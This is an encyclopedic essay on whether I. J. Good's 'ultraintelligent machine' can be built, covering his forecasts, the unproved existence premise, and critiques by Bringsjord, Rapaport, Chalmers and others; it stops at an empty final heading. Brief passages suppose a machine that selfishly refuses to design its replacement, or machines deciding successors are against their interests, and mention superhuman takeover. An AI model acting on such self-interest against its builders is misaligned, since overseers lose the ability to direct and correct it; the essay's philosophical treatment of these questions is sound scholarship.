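# Arguments that an ultraintelligent machine cannot be built, from I. J. Good's definition onward

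## Good's definition and his prediction

In a 1965 paper, the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far outdo every human at every kind of intellectual work. He argued that such a machine would design better machines than people can, that those machines would design better ones in turn, and that human intelligence would soon be left far behind. He called this an "intelligence explosion". Critics have argued on several grounds that no machine could meet his definition. Some appeal to theorems of mathematical logic, some to computational complexity (how quickly the work of solving a problem grows with its size), and others to the nature of human thought or the limits of what a designer can design. A weaker criticism is that nobody has shown the machine to be possible. Finding a flaw in a supposed proof of impossibility does not answer this criticism,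 because it does not show that the machine can exist.

Good (1916–2009) worked as a cryptologist with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre in the Second World War, and then with him on the design of computers at Manchester. He later became a professor at Virginia Tech. He was also a Bayesian. James Barrat explains in a book excerpt that Gizmodo published that a Bayesian can start with a personal degree of belief in a statement and revise it as evidence comes in. Good's forecasts are therefore best read as reports of how strongly he believed something at the time.

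### Four texts, 1959 to 1970

The earliest of his own writings that Good later cited for the intelligence explosion is a 1951 book review. He took up the idea again in a December 1958 lecture for IBM, which the company printed the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Much of the lecture concerns the perceptron, a network of simple artificial neurons that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped would form new concepts without precise programming. Towards the end, Good said it was "odds on", meaning more likely than not, that people would develop "a really useful artificial brain" within a hundred years. If they did, he guessed that the work would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from 1972 to 1988 counting from the lecture. He thought that once somebody had a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million,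 they could use it to work on a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. He added that mechanical brains would probably be of little use until they came near a critical size, so the world would pass quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a short chapter in the 1962 collection *The Scientist Speculates*, Good imagined engineers working up from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard to one at the level of "the baby Newton and better". Its makers would educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. An "explosive development in science" would follow, by which he meant one far faster than any before. He guessed that this would happen in 1978, which is also 20 years after the IBM lecture. Muehlhauser (2016), in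 *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, gives Good's accompanying cost estimate as 10 to the power of 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, or about $50 million to $5 billion. Good warned that he might be wrong and that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it probably did not.

Good did not use the word "ultraintelligent" in that chapter. He introduced it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which grew out of talks in Los Angeles in October 1962 and at a meeting of electrical engineers in January 1963. He finished a draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964. The paper opens with the claim that the survival of humanity depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Most of the paper concerns how a brain stores memories and meanings. It starts from the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that groups of neurons acting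 together, which Hebb called cell assemblies, carry thoughts. The definition is one sentence on the third page, and the forecast comes 45 pages later, in the conclusions.

Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, referred back to the argument, still expected the machine within a few decades, and proposed an association to deal with its dangers. According to Muehlhauser, Good now gave the date as "c. 1994 ± 10". In the eight years since 1962, his central guess had moved 16 years later.

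### The wording of the definition

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". "Man" here means human being, as it commonly did at the time. The wording sets a high standard but leaves some things open.

Good's definition requires a machine to "far surpass" even the cleverest person, so a machine as clever as Newton, or slightly cleverer, would not qualify. He set the standard this high for an economic reason. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since people can make human brains more easily by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary attainments would be uneconomical, but he thought Bowden had overlooked what a machine well above the human level could do, and he guessed that such a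 machine might cost only twice as much. He gave no unit for "far", however. One can count wins in chess, but poetry and political judgement have no agreed scale, so two people could disagree about whether a machine had surpassed the best human work by a wide or a narrow margin. Speed alone would presumably not settle the question. In the 1962 chapter, Good described the disappointing outcome as machines that write music and poetry very fast but in a way that looks uninspired by gifted human standards.

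"All" is the most demanding word in the definition. A machine that beats every grandmaster and proves new theorems, but cannot tell a good story, is not ultraintelligent in Good's sense. A critic who wants to show that no machine can meet the definition therefore has to find only one intellectual activity at which machines must fall short, while a defender has to cover every one. Read literally, the definition is impossible to meet, because a careful person never loses at noughts and crosses and no machine can far surpass perfect play. Good can hardly have meant to include such cases. The sensible reading restricts "all" to activities in which the best human performance can be improved on, and the question is then how many such activities there are and how much improvement each allows.

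By "intellectual activities" Good meant things that a thinker does, and he set no requirements for what the thinker is like inside. He explicitly included the design of machines. Elsewhere in the paper he expected the machine to use ordinary language fluently, to translate, and perhaps to write fine prose and poetry. He treated the question of whether a machine could feel pain as one of the ethical problems that the invention would bring, and he did not make feeling a condition of ultraintelligence. A machine with no experiences could therefore qualify if it performed these activities well enough. Someone who believes that real understanding requires consciousness, and that understanding is an intellectual activity, will reject this reading, but that disagreement is about the mind rather than engineering.

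Good's definition compares the machine with "any man however clever", so the machine must beat the best person in each field, including Newton at physics and the best poet at poetry. Good applied this standard when he tried to estimate the machine's value. He adopted an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and said that an ultraintelligent machine would by definition be worth far more, "although the sign is uncertain". The definition does not cover organisations, although large groups of people design most complicated machines, and a machine could outdo each engineer in a firm of ten thousand without outdoing the firm. It also leaves open whether "any man" includes people who might yet be born. Good might have been expected to settle this point, since he had written in 1962 about breeding human geniuses on purpose.

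### Definition, conditional and prediction

Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine only fixes the meaning of the term. He also made two claims about the world. The first is that if such a machine exists, it can design better machines, and an intelligence explosion follows. The second is a prediction that people will build one by a certain time. Either claim could be false even if the other is true.

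Later writers have often run Good's definition, conditional and prediction together. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, an essay that did much to spread the idea of a runaway in machine intelligence, quoted all three as one block. An ellipsis in the middle skips from the third page of Good's paper to its conclusions. Vinge was more careful in his own words. He noted the controversy over whether people can create a machine equal to a human, and wrote only that if they can, more intelligent ones will follow shortly. Barrat, in the excerpt on Gizmodo, introduced the definition and what follows it as a "simple and elegant proof", though it proves at most the conditional.

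Good's passage is compressed, even as an argument for the conditional. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at all such activities surpasses them at design. He left the next step to the reader: if people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, a far better designer should be able to make a better one. This assumes that the first machine can be improved on and that greater skill in design leads to a better product. For an explosion, the same must hold for each successor, with gains that do not dwindle. If each generation improved on the last by half as much as the one before, the total improvement would never exceed twice the first step. Good wrote that the explosion would come "unquestionably", which seems too strong a claim for one sentence of argument to support.

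The conditional also requires less of a machine than the definition does. Of all the intellectual activities the definition covers, the conditional depends on only one, the design of machines. A machine that was brilliant at engineering but bad at poetry would not meet the definition, yet it could still start the process. Good's earlier texts make this clearer, since in 1959 the machine only had to be "good enough" to work on a better one, and in 1962 it was around Newton's level. An argument that machines can never equal human beings at some activity may therefore show that no machine can meet the definition without ruling out the explosion, unless machine design depends on that activity.

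Good wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century and that it would be the last invention they need make, because it would lead to an intelligence explosion. He gave these claims together a probability of more than one half, so his probability for the machine alone must have been at least as high.

No such machine had been built by 1978, or by the end of the century. Others also expected too much too soon. Muehlhauser, who collected early forecasts for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, places the peak of hype about artificial intelligence between 1956 and 1973 and describes its failure as undeniable. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* likewise judges that the dates given in its six predictions from before 1980 were probably systematically too soon, compared with those in later predictions.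 But Good was optimistic even compared with his contemporaries. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, reported by Muehlhauser, only 27% expected a machine with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50.

How much the missed dates count against the possibility of the machine depends on why one thinks the forecasts failed. A forecast of slightly better than even odds fails nearly half the time, so the failure of the 1965 forecast is weak evidence on its own. The failure of the 1959 forecast is stronger evidence, because Good put the likely dates for success in a fairly narrow band. Suppose, for illustration, that he gave a 60% chance to success within the century and put nine tenths of that chance before 1989. When 1989 arrived without the machine, 6 points of probability would remain on later success, against 40 on no success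 by 2058, and his confidence should have dropped from 60% to about 13%. A Bayesian could avoid that conclusion by deciding that the timetable was poor and spreading the dates out again. By 1970 Good had moved his dates later. Doing this once or twice is reasonable, but a forecaster who does it indefinitely no longer treats missed dates as evidence.

### Three grades of possibility

The claim that an ultraintelligent machine is possible can mean at least three things. Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. A wheel that drives a mill for ever without any supply of energy is logically possible, although physics forbids it, but a four-sided triangle is not. Something is physically possible if the laws of nature also allow it. A solid gold ball a kilometre across is physically possible, even though people have never mined anywhere near enough gold to make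 one. Something is practically possible if people can achieve it with the means they have or could get. A railway tunnel under the English Channel was practically possible in 1965, although nobody had built it yet. Whatever is practically possible is also physically possible, and whatever is physically possible is also logically possible, but the reverse does not hold.

Good's definition requires at most that an ultraintelligent machine be logically possible. Even a contradictory definition can be stated, as when mathematicians define "the largest prime number" and then prove that there is none, but it could never apply to anything. His conditional claim about an intelligence explosion is of interest only if the machine is physically possible. A ship that travelled faster than light could reach the nearest star in under five years, but this is of no use to shipbuilders, who cannot build one.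 The claim about the explosion would be just as useless if the laws of nature ruled out the ultraintelligent machine or the better machines it is supposed to design. Good's prediction requires that building the machine be practically possible by a certain date.

For the same reason, the objections to Good differ in how much they would refute. Showing that the idea of the machine is contradictory would refute everything he said about it except the definition, while showing that the machine would cost too much or take too much skill to build would refute only his prediction. Good himself saw that money could be an obstacle. Using Keynes as his unit of value, he doubted that anyone would put up more than a "millikeynes", or 100 million pounds, and he remarked that even this might be hard to raise without first building the machine.

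Short of building an ultraintelligent machine, the most direct way to show that it is practically possible would be to produce a workable design. Good did not claim to have one. He wrote that he would suggest "no blueprint", that one of his aims was to pinpoint some of the difficulties, and that his conclusions were primarily opinions. He guessed that the machine would have a very large artificial neural network, with a great many parts working at once, and would be educated by reward and punishment. But his prediction assumes that people can build a machine that meets the definition. This assumption, which may be called the existence premise, does not follow from the definition or from the conditional.

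## The objection that a definition does not show the thing can exist

The objection that nobody has shown the existence premise to be true is modest, because it allows that the machine may be possible. But it applies to Good's forecast even if the more ambitious objections all fail.

### The steps of Good's argument

Good packed his argument into three sentences. Written out with the assumptions he left unstated, and with his forecast added, it has eight steps:

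1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass every human at all intellectual activities (the definition).
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can (from 1 and 2).
4. If a machine can design better machines than people can, it will design one better than itself, the new machine will do the same, and an intelligence explosion will follow.
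5. So if people build an ultraintelligent machine, an intelligence explosion will follow (from 3 and 4).
6. People can build an ultraintelligent machine (the existence premise).
7. If people can build one, they will.
8. So there will be an intelligence explosion (from 5, 6 and 7).

The existence premise enters only at step 6. Someone who thinks the machine is impossible can therefore accept the first five steps without contradiction, and those steps alone are no reason to expect an explosion.

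Good's wording makes it easy to miss that his definition does not show the machine can exist. He first wrote about what the machine "could" design and what "would" then happen, as suits a supposition. But he concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", treating the machine as something that is going to exist. He gave no reason for the change.

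The conditional at step 5 can also be true for a trivial reason. In the standard logic that mathematicians use, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So if nobody ever builds an ultraintelligent machine, "if somebody builds one, an explosion follows" is true, and so is "if somebody builds one, no explosion follows." Good meant something stronger, that the machine's skill at design would cause the explosion. But even this stronger conditional can be true of a machine that cannot exist.

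### Two machines that cannot exist

A halting program would examine any other program, together with its input, and always determine correctly whether that program will eventually halt or run for ever. It could be used on Goldbach's conjecture, unproved since 1742, which states that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. A student could write a short program that checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and halts at the first exception. The halting program could determine whether the student's program ever halts, so it is true, and not just by a technicality, that anyone who had the halting program could settle the conjecture.

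But there is no such program. In 1936 Alan Turing proved a closely related result, that no machine can tell of every other machine whether it will go on printing digits for ever. The usual modern proof for halting uses the same idea:

1. Suppose somebody has written the halting program, and call it H.
2. A programmer can then write a second program, D, with H as one of its parts. D takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when it receives its own text as input.
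3. If H answers that the program halts, D goes into an endless loop. If H answers that it runs for ever, D halts.
4. Now give D its own text. If H answers that D halts, D runs for ever. If H answers that D runs for ever, D halts.
5. H is wrong in both cases, although it was supposed to be always right. So nobody can have written H.

The description of H looks harmless, and a competent programmer might have spent years trying to write it. The contradiction appears only when somebody thinks of D. So even logical possibility, the weakest of the three grades, is not something a reader can check by looking at a definition and finding nothing wrong with it. (Some critics claim to find a hidden contradiction in Good's definition too, in the idea of outdoing people at everything.)

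Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. This does not rule out a program that gives the right answer for most of the programs people actually write, and programmers already use tools that prove halting in many ordinary cases. Good defined his machine by comparison with people, so it could make mistakes and still far surpass people who make more of them. Proving such a machine impossible would therefore require showing that people can do something machines cannot, not just that machines have limits.

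A perpetual motion machine of the classic kind delivers more energy than it takes in. For centuries inventors drew wheels with weights on hinged arms. The arms swing outwards on the falling side, so that side always seems to pull harder. The design fails because at any moment fewer weights hang on that side, and the pulls cancel out. The idea contains no contradiction, but physicists ruled out all such machines in the 1840s, when they established that energy is neither created nor destroyed.

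One can reason about a perpetual motion machine just as Good reasoned about an ultraintelligent one. If an inventor had a wheel that produced more energy than it used, it could power a factory that made more wheels, those wheels could power more factories, and energy would soon cost almost nothing. The reasoning is sound enough, but nobody needs to plan for this outcome because the wheel cannot be built.

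Neither example is evidence that an ultraintelligent machine is impossible. In 1871 the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev described an undiscovered element, and four years later another chemist found it and named it gallium. Mendeleev's description did not guarantee that the element existed, just as the inventors' drawings did not guarantee that the wheel would work. But the wheel conflicts with a known law and the halting program with a theorem, while gallium conflicted with no known law or theorem. Anyone who classes Good's machine with the wheel has to say which law or theorem it would break.

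### Existence by definition

Some philosophers have tried to prove that God exists from a definition or a concept alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments* traces the attempt back to Anselm of Canterbury in the eleventh century and gives a simple version of it: God has every perfection by definition, existence is a perfection, and so God exists. According to the entry, we can conclude only that God exists *by definition*, which means that nothing would count as God unless it existed, and it does not follow from this that God exists.

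An ultraintelligent machine cannot be defined into existence either. If somebody defined an "actual ultraintelligent machine" as an ultraintelligent machine that exists, every actual ultraintelligent machine would exist by definition, but there might still be none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leibniz held that Descartes's version of the argument for God fails unless someone first shows that a supremely perfect being is possible. Good's readers can likewise ask to be shown that an ultraintelligent machine is possible. Even if it is, people would still have to build one.

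Good avoided Anselm's mistake by leaving existence out of his definition and arguing for it separately, from facts about brains and computers. In the 1962 chapter, he noted that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, of which only about a million were spent in human form. He inferred that most of the work lies in reaching the intelligence of a small lizard, and that the rest is largely a matter of a bigger brain. He also considered whether a brain with too many neurons might become unmanageable, as an overgrown business can, which would explain why people are not much cleverer than they are. But he preferred explanations that would not apply to a machine, such as the possibility that the human head is about as large as it can be without making its owner top-heavy.

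This is an argument from evidence, so a critic has to answer it with evidence. It is also weak, because Good had no design for the lizard-level machine on which the rest of the argument depended. He made some progress by replacing a large unproved assumption with a smaller one, but he did not establish the premise.

One definition of artificial intelligence does guarantee that it can be achieved. In *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter in the second edition of their textbook on artificial intelligence, Russell and Norvig define the field as the search for the best agent program on a given architecture. An agent program is the software that decides what a machine does, and the architecture is the hardware it runs on. They conclude that artificial intelligence is "by definition possible". A computer with k bits of storage can hold exactly 2 to the power of k different programs, so someone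 could find the best one by listing and testing them all. Turing's theorem does not prevent this search, because the tester can give every program a fixed time limit.

Russell and Norvig's conclusion is correct for the definition they chose. With 10 bits there are 1,024 programs, and one of them must score at least as well as all the others. With 300 bits there are about 2 × 10 to the power of 90 programs, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could carry out the search. They admit that the search might not be feasible when k, the number of bits, is large, and reply that philosophers deal with the theoretical.

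The best program on a given machine need not be any good. A pocket calculator has a best possible program for writing sonnets, but that program would write bad ones. Russell and Norvig's definition compares programs only with one another, so some program always ranks first, even if others tie with it. Good's definition compares the machine with the cleverest human beings, and it is possible that no program on any hardware people can build reaches that level. To show that an ultraintelligent machine can exist, one must add that on some such hardware the best program would far surpass people, which is the existence premise again. Russell and Norvig seem aware of this, since they write that they are tempted to stop at their easy answer, but that philosophers want to compare the human architecture with the machine one.

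### From "if" to "when"

The change from "would" to "is" in Good's passage is an example of a more general habit, which the philosopher Alfred Nordmann called "foreshortening the conditional". His *If and Then* (2007) criticised debates about nanotechnology, especially about its use to remove the physical and mental limits of human beings. He objected to ethical discussion that constructs "an incredible future" and makes it credible before judging it. *Against nanoethics*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, describes a writer who starts by saying that *if* a powerful form of nanotechnology is possible, *then* society must prepare for an age of abundance. Readers take the second half as a call to act now and forget the "if". Discussing the consequences makes the technology seem likely, although nobody has tested whether it is.

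His target was nanotechnology, but the criticism applies to anyone who argues from Good's conditional to the need for urgent action without examining the premise that such a machine can exist. One reasonable reply is that people may prepare for an unlikely machine if the consequences would be grave enough, just as a householder insures against a fire that will probably never happen. The householder, however, has some idea of how often houses burn down. If the machine were impossible, the right amount to spend on preparing for it would be nothing, so the reply still needs an estimate of how likely the machine is, which a more vivid description of the consequences does not provide.

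Some defenders of the idea argue for the claims separately. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, argue first that there is a substantial chance of human-level artificial intelligence before 2100, and then that, if it arrives, there is a good chance that machines far above the human level will follow. They also decline to tell detailed stories about the future because a story with many probable steps can be improbable as a whole, a point for which they cite Nordmann.

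A harsher criticism appeared the same year in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. In the chapter "Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic", Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello compared belief in the coming of vastly superhuman machines with belief in miracles. They made the comparison, without calling the machines supernatural, because both beliefs concern momentous events that nobody has seen and that are far from the present. They argued that both beliefs need some kind of support. An empiricist would ask for direct observation, and a rationalist for a valid argument whose premises are each at least probable. A fideist believes with little or no evidence.

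Nobody has observed an ultraintelligent machine, so the claim that one can exist depends entirely on the argument for it. Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello addressed the version in Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010), which has three premises: people will create machines with human-level intelligence; if so, machines above that level will follow; and if so, machines far above it will follow. They accepted that the argument is valid and mainly attacked the first premise, which plays much the same role as Good's existence premise.

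They began by showing that the first premise is not certain. Mathematicians have described infinite-time Turing machines, imaginary computers that can go through infinitely many steps and then carry on. Such a machine could solve the halting problem for ordinary programs by running each one forever and then checking whether it had stopped. Suppose that human minds have powers of this kind, while artificial intelligence and the process of building it do not. Machines would then never reach the human level. These suppositions are consistent, so the first premise could be false. This is correct but proves very little, since almost any prediction about the world could be false without contradiction. They went on to claim that the premise is not even beyond reasonable doubt. That claim requires some reason to think that human minds might really have such powers, and showing that the suppositions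 are consistent does not provide one.

They argued from the machines of 2012 that the premise was not even probable. A toddler, they wrote, could converse far better than any computer, and no computer could write a program from a mathematical description of a simple function as well as a beginner could. They conceded that this "isn't much of an argument". Language models now hold long conversations and write programs well beyond the level of an introductory class. This removes the evidence they gave against the premise, though it does not prove the premise.

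Another of their arguments did not depend on the state of the technology. They said believers cannot know that superhuman machines are probable without being able to say how the intelligence of such machines would differ from ours. They wanted the difference stated in terms of which functions each could compute, and did not accept greater speed as an answer. This seems the wrong test. Given unlimited time and paper, Newton and an ordinary clerk can both follow any step-by-step procedure, so they may not differ at all by this measure, yet Newton was by far the better physicist. Good defined the difference by how well the work is done, and people can often judge that without a theory of what produces it.

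Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello asked too little of believers in one respect. Suppose the first premise has a probability of 60%, and each of the two later ones has a 60% probability given the one before. Every premise then passes their test for a rational belief, but the conclusion has a probability of only about 22%. Believers need considerably more probable premises to conclude that the explosion is more likely than not.

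Vinge replied in the same volume that pure rationalism is not much use outside mathematics, and that planners must often work with a range of scenarios instead. This is a fair defence of taking the possibility seriously, but not of being confident in it. The technology writer Kevin Kelly makes a charge similar to the 2012 chapter's, but conditionally. He writes that the idea of a superhuman takeover is "more akin to a religious belief" if its key assumptions have no basis in evidence. Neither criticism is a claim that the machine is impossible. The 2012 chapter says outright that its conclusion does not make the prediction false, since a person can believe something true for bad reasons.

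### The burden of proof

Selmer Bringsjord later agreed to argue the "No" side in a proposed debate book. In *Will AI Succeed?* (2022), a draft of the "Yes" side, the computer scientist William Rapaport places the burden of proof on the "No" side. Rapaport treats artificial intelligence as the study of how far cognition (perceiving, reasoning, using language and so on) is computable. He argues that because computability is a mathematical notion, only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition is not computable. Such proofs exist for other problems, and everyone accepts the one for the halting problem, but none about cognition is generally accepted. He concludes that there is no known logical or mathematical reason to think that artificial intelligence will fail. He does not argue about physical limits or suggest that the programs would be easy to write.

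The lack of an accepted proof that an ultraintelligent machine is impossible does not show that one is possible. In 1935 nobody had published a proof that the halting program was impossible, though it was. The lack of a disproof is some evidence when able critics have spent decades looking for one, but it is weaker evidence here than it would be in ordinary mathematics. Turing could prove his theorem because "halts" has an exact meaning. Nobody has described human thought as a whole that precisely, so a proof in either direction would be hard to construct.

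Rapaport is also asking about a different machine from Good's. He asks whether artificial intelligence can match human intelligence, but Good's machine must far surpass it, so computing everything a human mind does would not be enough. However, Good's machine would not have to reproduce human thinking. If some part of human thought turned out not to be computable, a machine might still do the same work better by another method, just as a halting checker can be useful without being perfect.

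Rapaport and the 2012 chapter can both be right about the burden of proof. Anyone who predicts that people will build the machine within a century must give reasons beyond the failure of every impossibility proof. Showing that believers have a weak case does not establish that nobody can ever build it, since that claim needs a law or a theorem. Someone who makes neither claim has nothing to prove, but may still need a rough probability to decide what to do.

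In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines or attempts to square the circle, which means using ruler and compasses to construct a square with the same area as a given circle. It was right about both, but physicists did not establish the conservation of energy until some seventy years later, and nobody proved that squaring the circle is impossible until 1882. The academicians relied mainly on a long record of failure, which was a good reason to stop reading the submissions but not a proof. Good's missed dates are also a record of failure, but a much shorter one, and computers have improved enormously in the meantime, while no perpetual motion machine ever came closer to working.

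## The case that such a machine can be built

By the end of the 1950s many scientists had begun to suspect that intelligent machines were feasible. According to Good (1959), no program yet came very close to thinking, and the scientists' main reason was instead that electronic circuits handle information very fast and very reliably. Because a brain also handles information, Good begins his case for the existence premise by asking how much electronic equipment it would take to match one.

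### From a small lizard to Newton

In 1962 Good proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence (presumably the capacity to learn) of a small lizard and working up to a baby Newton, and he gave rough relative costs. He thought engineers who had built the lizard could probably reach the level of a human baby at many times the expense, and that of a baby Newton for a further small percentage. They would teach the machine by demonstration, reward and punishment, and later by talking to it, then teach it how it was built and have it design a better one. If it turned out to be selfish and refused to design its replacement, they could let it improve itself instead, for example by growing.

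The small percentage is the most persuasive part of the plan. Newton's brain had roughly the same number and kinds of parts as anybody else's, so whatever made him a great physicist cannot have needed much extra material. Engineers who could build an ordinary mind would already have nearly all the equipment for an extraordinary one. They would still have to find out what the difference was, which might be hard even if it required little extra material.

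Good estimated that the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has about 10¹⁰ neurons. He gave each neuron perhaps a hundred dendrites, the branches through which it receives signals, for a total of 10¹². He expected the machine to be expensive because of these figures. He then remarked that electronic components would work about a million times as fast as neurons, so he might have set the cost too high. He did not work out the saving, but he may have reasoned roughly that if one circuit can do the work of a million neurons by simulating each in turn, ten thousand circuits can do the work of the whole cortex.

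Faster circuits do not reduce the storage the machine needs, however. A circuit that stands in for a million neurons still has to look up each one's connections and their strengths, so the machine must hold a record of every connection. Good's count of dendrites also understated how many connections there are. In the 1965 paper he revised the figures to five billion neurons, each with 20 to 80 dendrites and thousands of synapses, the junctions at which one neuron signals to another. He added that a speaker at a recent meeting had put the figure at 300,000. If that means synapses per neuron, the cortex has 1.5 × 10¹⁵ of them, or 1,500 times the number of dendrites he had allowed for in 1962. His cost estimate rose too. The middle of his 1962 range comes to about five cents per neuron, while in 1965 he supposed ten dollars per artificial neuron and a hundred billion dollars for simulating them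 all. Errors this large matter a great deal to a forecast of when people could afford the machine, but they do not show that it cannot be built.

The larger gap in the arithmetic is that knowing how many parts a brain has does not tell us how to arrange them. Good mentioned an estimate that a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human one, and joked that perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent. If they are not, then the number of neurons is not enough, and the step from lizard to baby needs more than a bigger brain. Good also reported a warning from a colleague, R. A. Fairthorne, that experiments on artificial neural networks may be very misleading when the networks are too small. This warning applies both to sceptics who cite a small network's failure and to enthusiasts who cite its success.

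In 1965 Good argued that his neural network would need to be "ultraparallel", with a vast number of neurons working at once. He expected computer pulses to be perhaps a million times faster than the brain's. But the brain has five billion neurons working in parallel, so a computer that did one thing at a time would still be about 5,000 times too slow, if each pulse did the same amount of work in both. Good was not certain of this, because neurons are unreliable and the brain may use many of them where a few dependable components would do. He imagined giving each artificial neuron a tiny radio transmitter and receiver, so that more accurate tuning between two neurons made a stronger connection. A connection that helped activate or inhibit a neuron would have a small chance of becoming one step stronger, and after long disuse it would have a small chance of becoming weaker.

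Good's guess that the machine would be a neural network made the existence premise easier to defend. He thought that a designer who wanted to write down the meaning of every sentence in a formal language would first have to solve all the problems of semantics. A network that learned as a child does might pick up meanings without anyone solving those problems. On this view, people only need to know how to make something that can learn to think. Today's leading systems are also very large artificial neural networks that work in parallel, though they use ordinary chips rather than radios.

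### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers made a more careful case in 2010, in a three-premise argument that Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello later criticised. He gave each premise a level of intelligence and a rough date. The first is that a machine at least as intelligent as an average human being will exist within centuries. The second is that a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human being will follow within decades. The third is that, within decades more, there will be a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers put the chance of a human-level machine before 2100 at over one half.

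Good's machine lies between the last two levels. A machine only slightly cleverer than Newton would satisfy Chalmers's second step without being ultraintelligent, while one as far above Newton as Newton was above a mouse would easily qualify. In Good's 1965 account, the ultraintelligent machine comes first and sets off the explosion. Chalmers starts the process of improvement earlier, with a machine just above the human level that designs a better one, and the vastly superior machine comes at the end of the series. Good's 1962 plan has the same order, since his artificial Newton designs the larger machine. The claim that machines can go on designing better machines is then part of the case for the existence premise. If it fails, people would have to design an ultraintelligent machine themselves.

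Chalmers attached the condition "absent defeaters" to every step. A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war might be one, or a shortage of energy or money. People might also decide not to build the machines, governments might forbid them, or the machines themselves might see that creating successors was not in their interests. Chalmers thought a lack of will was the most likely obstacle. He did not count everything that would stop the explosion as a defeater, since that would have made his conclusion nearly empty. If it turned out that nobody had the ability to build the machine, his argument would be wrong.

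With this condition, the argument is mostly about what people and machines can do. That makes it more useful than a forecast for testing the existence premise, because a treaty permanently banning the machine would make the forecast false without affecting the premise.

### Copying a brain or rerunning evolution

Chalmers's main argument for a human-level machine is that people could copy a brain. He calls the brain a machine because, like the heart, it is a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. If engineers can simulate those parts closely enough, the simulation will behave approximately as the person would. Chalmers stipulates for this argument that intelligence is a matter of behaviour, so the simulation would count as intelligent whether or not it understood or felt anything. This stipulation fits Good's definition, which concerns what the machine can do.

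An advantage of this argument is that it doesn't require a theory of intelligence, since one could copy the brain's processes without understanding how they produce intelligence. But Chalmers does assume that those processes can be simulated as closely as one likes. McBride (2017), in *Scientists in silico?*, quotes a general principle of this kind, the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, according to which a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. He also quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen's caveat that nobody has deduced the principle from the laws of physics, partly because nobody yet knows all those laws.

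The emulation argument can survive even if that principle fails. Chalmers replied that if the brain depends on some physical process that no digital computer can imitate, engineers might build a device that uses the same process. His argument would fail if the brain depended on a process that is not physical, or that no artefact could contain. Some dualists believe that a non-physical mind acts on the brain. Chalmers saw little evidence for this but did not regard the matter as entirely settled.

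It is much less clear whether people will ever manage the copying. The critic Arkady Plotnitsky objected that the brain may be too complex. In a reply to his critics published in 2012, Chalmers allowed the rest of this century for simulating individual cells and their connections, a second century for whatever structure remained, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that such estimates "are not science", though they do seem generous. They don't support the expectation that the machine will arrive in twenty years, but the existence premise doesn't depend on when the machine is built.

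Chalmers's other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, ought to be able to produce it much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar point in 1976 by comparing thinking with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people mastered it. But Shulman and Bostrom (2012) pointed out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that any species able to wonder how hard intelligence is to produce lives on a planet where it evolved, even if it appeared on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the planets with life. So the fact that intelligence evolved here does not by itself show that it is easy to produce.

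How much this weakens the argument depends on how one should reason from one's own existence, which philosophers dispute. Some hold that a person should favour hypotheses on which there are more observers. If so, the existence of human beings is evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Others think this conclusion is reached too easily and look for independent cases, such as the octopus, whose intelligence evolved separately from ours. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the record of life on Earth rules out many particular ways in which intelligence might be exceptionally hard to evolve, and so should raise confidence that a human-level machine can be built. But they also found that the record is still consistent with intelligence being exceptionally hard to evolve.

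Shulman and Bostrom also estimated how much computing power it would take to rerun evolution. They generously assumed that all the animals alive at one time have 10²⁵ neurons between them, and that nervous systems have been evolving for a billion years. A simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations to simulate one second of activity, so fitting the billion years into one year of computing would require 10³⁷ operations per second. Other neuron models gave figures from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, while the fastest supercomputer of the day managed 10¹⁶. Engineers could skip much of what evolution did, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, but Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether this would reduce the computation by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers relied mainly on emulation and treated the evolutionary argument as secondary.

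### What the brain proves

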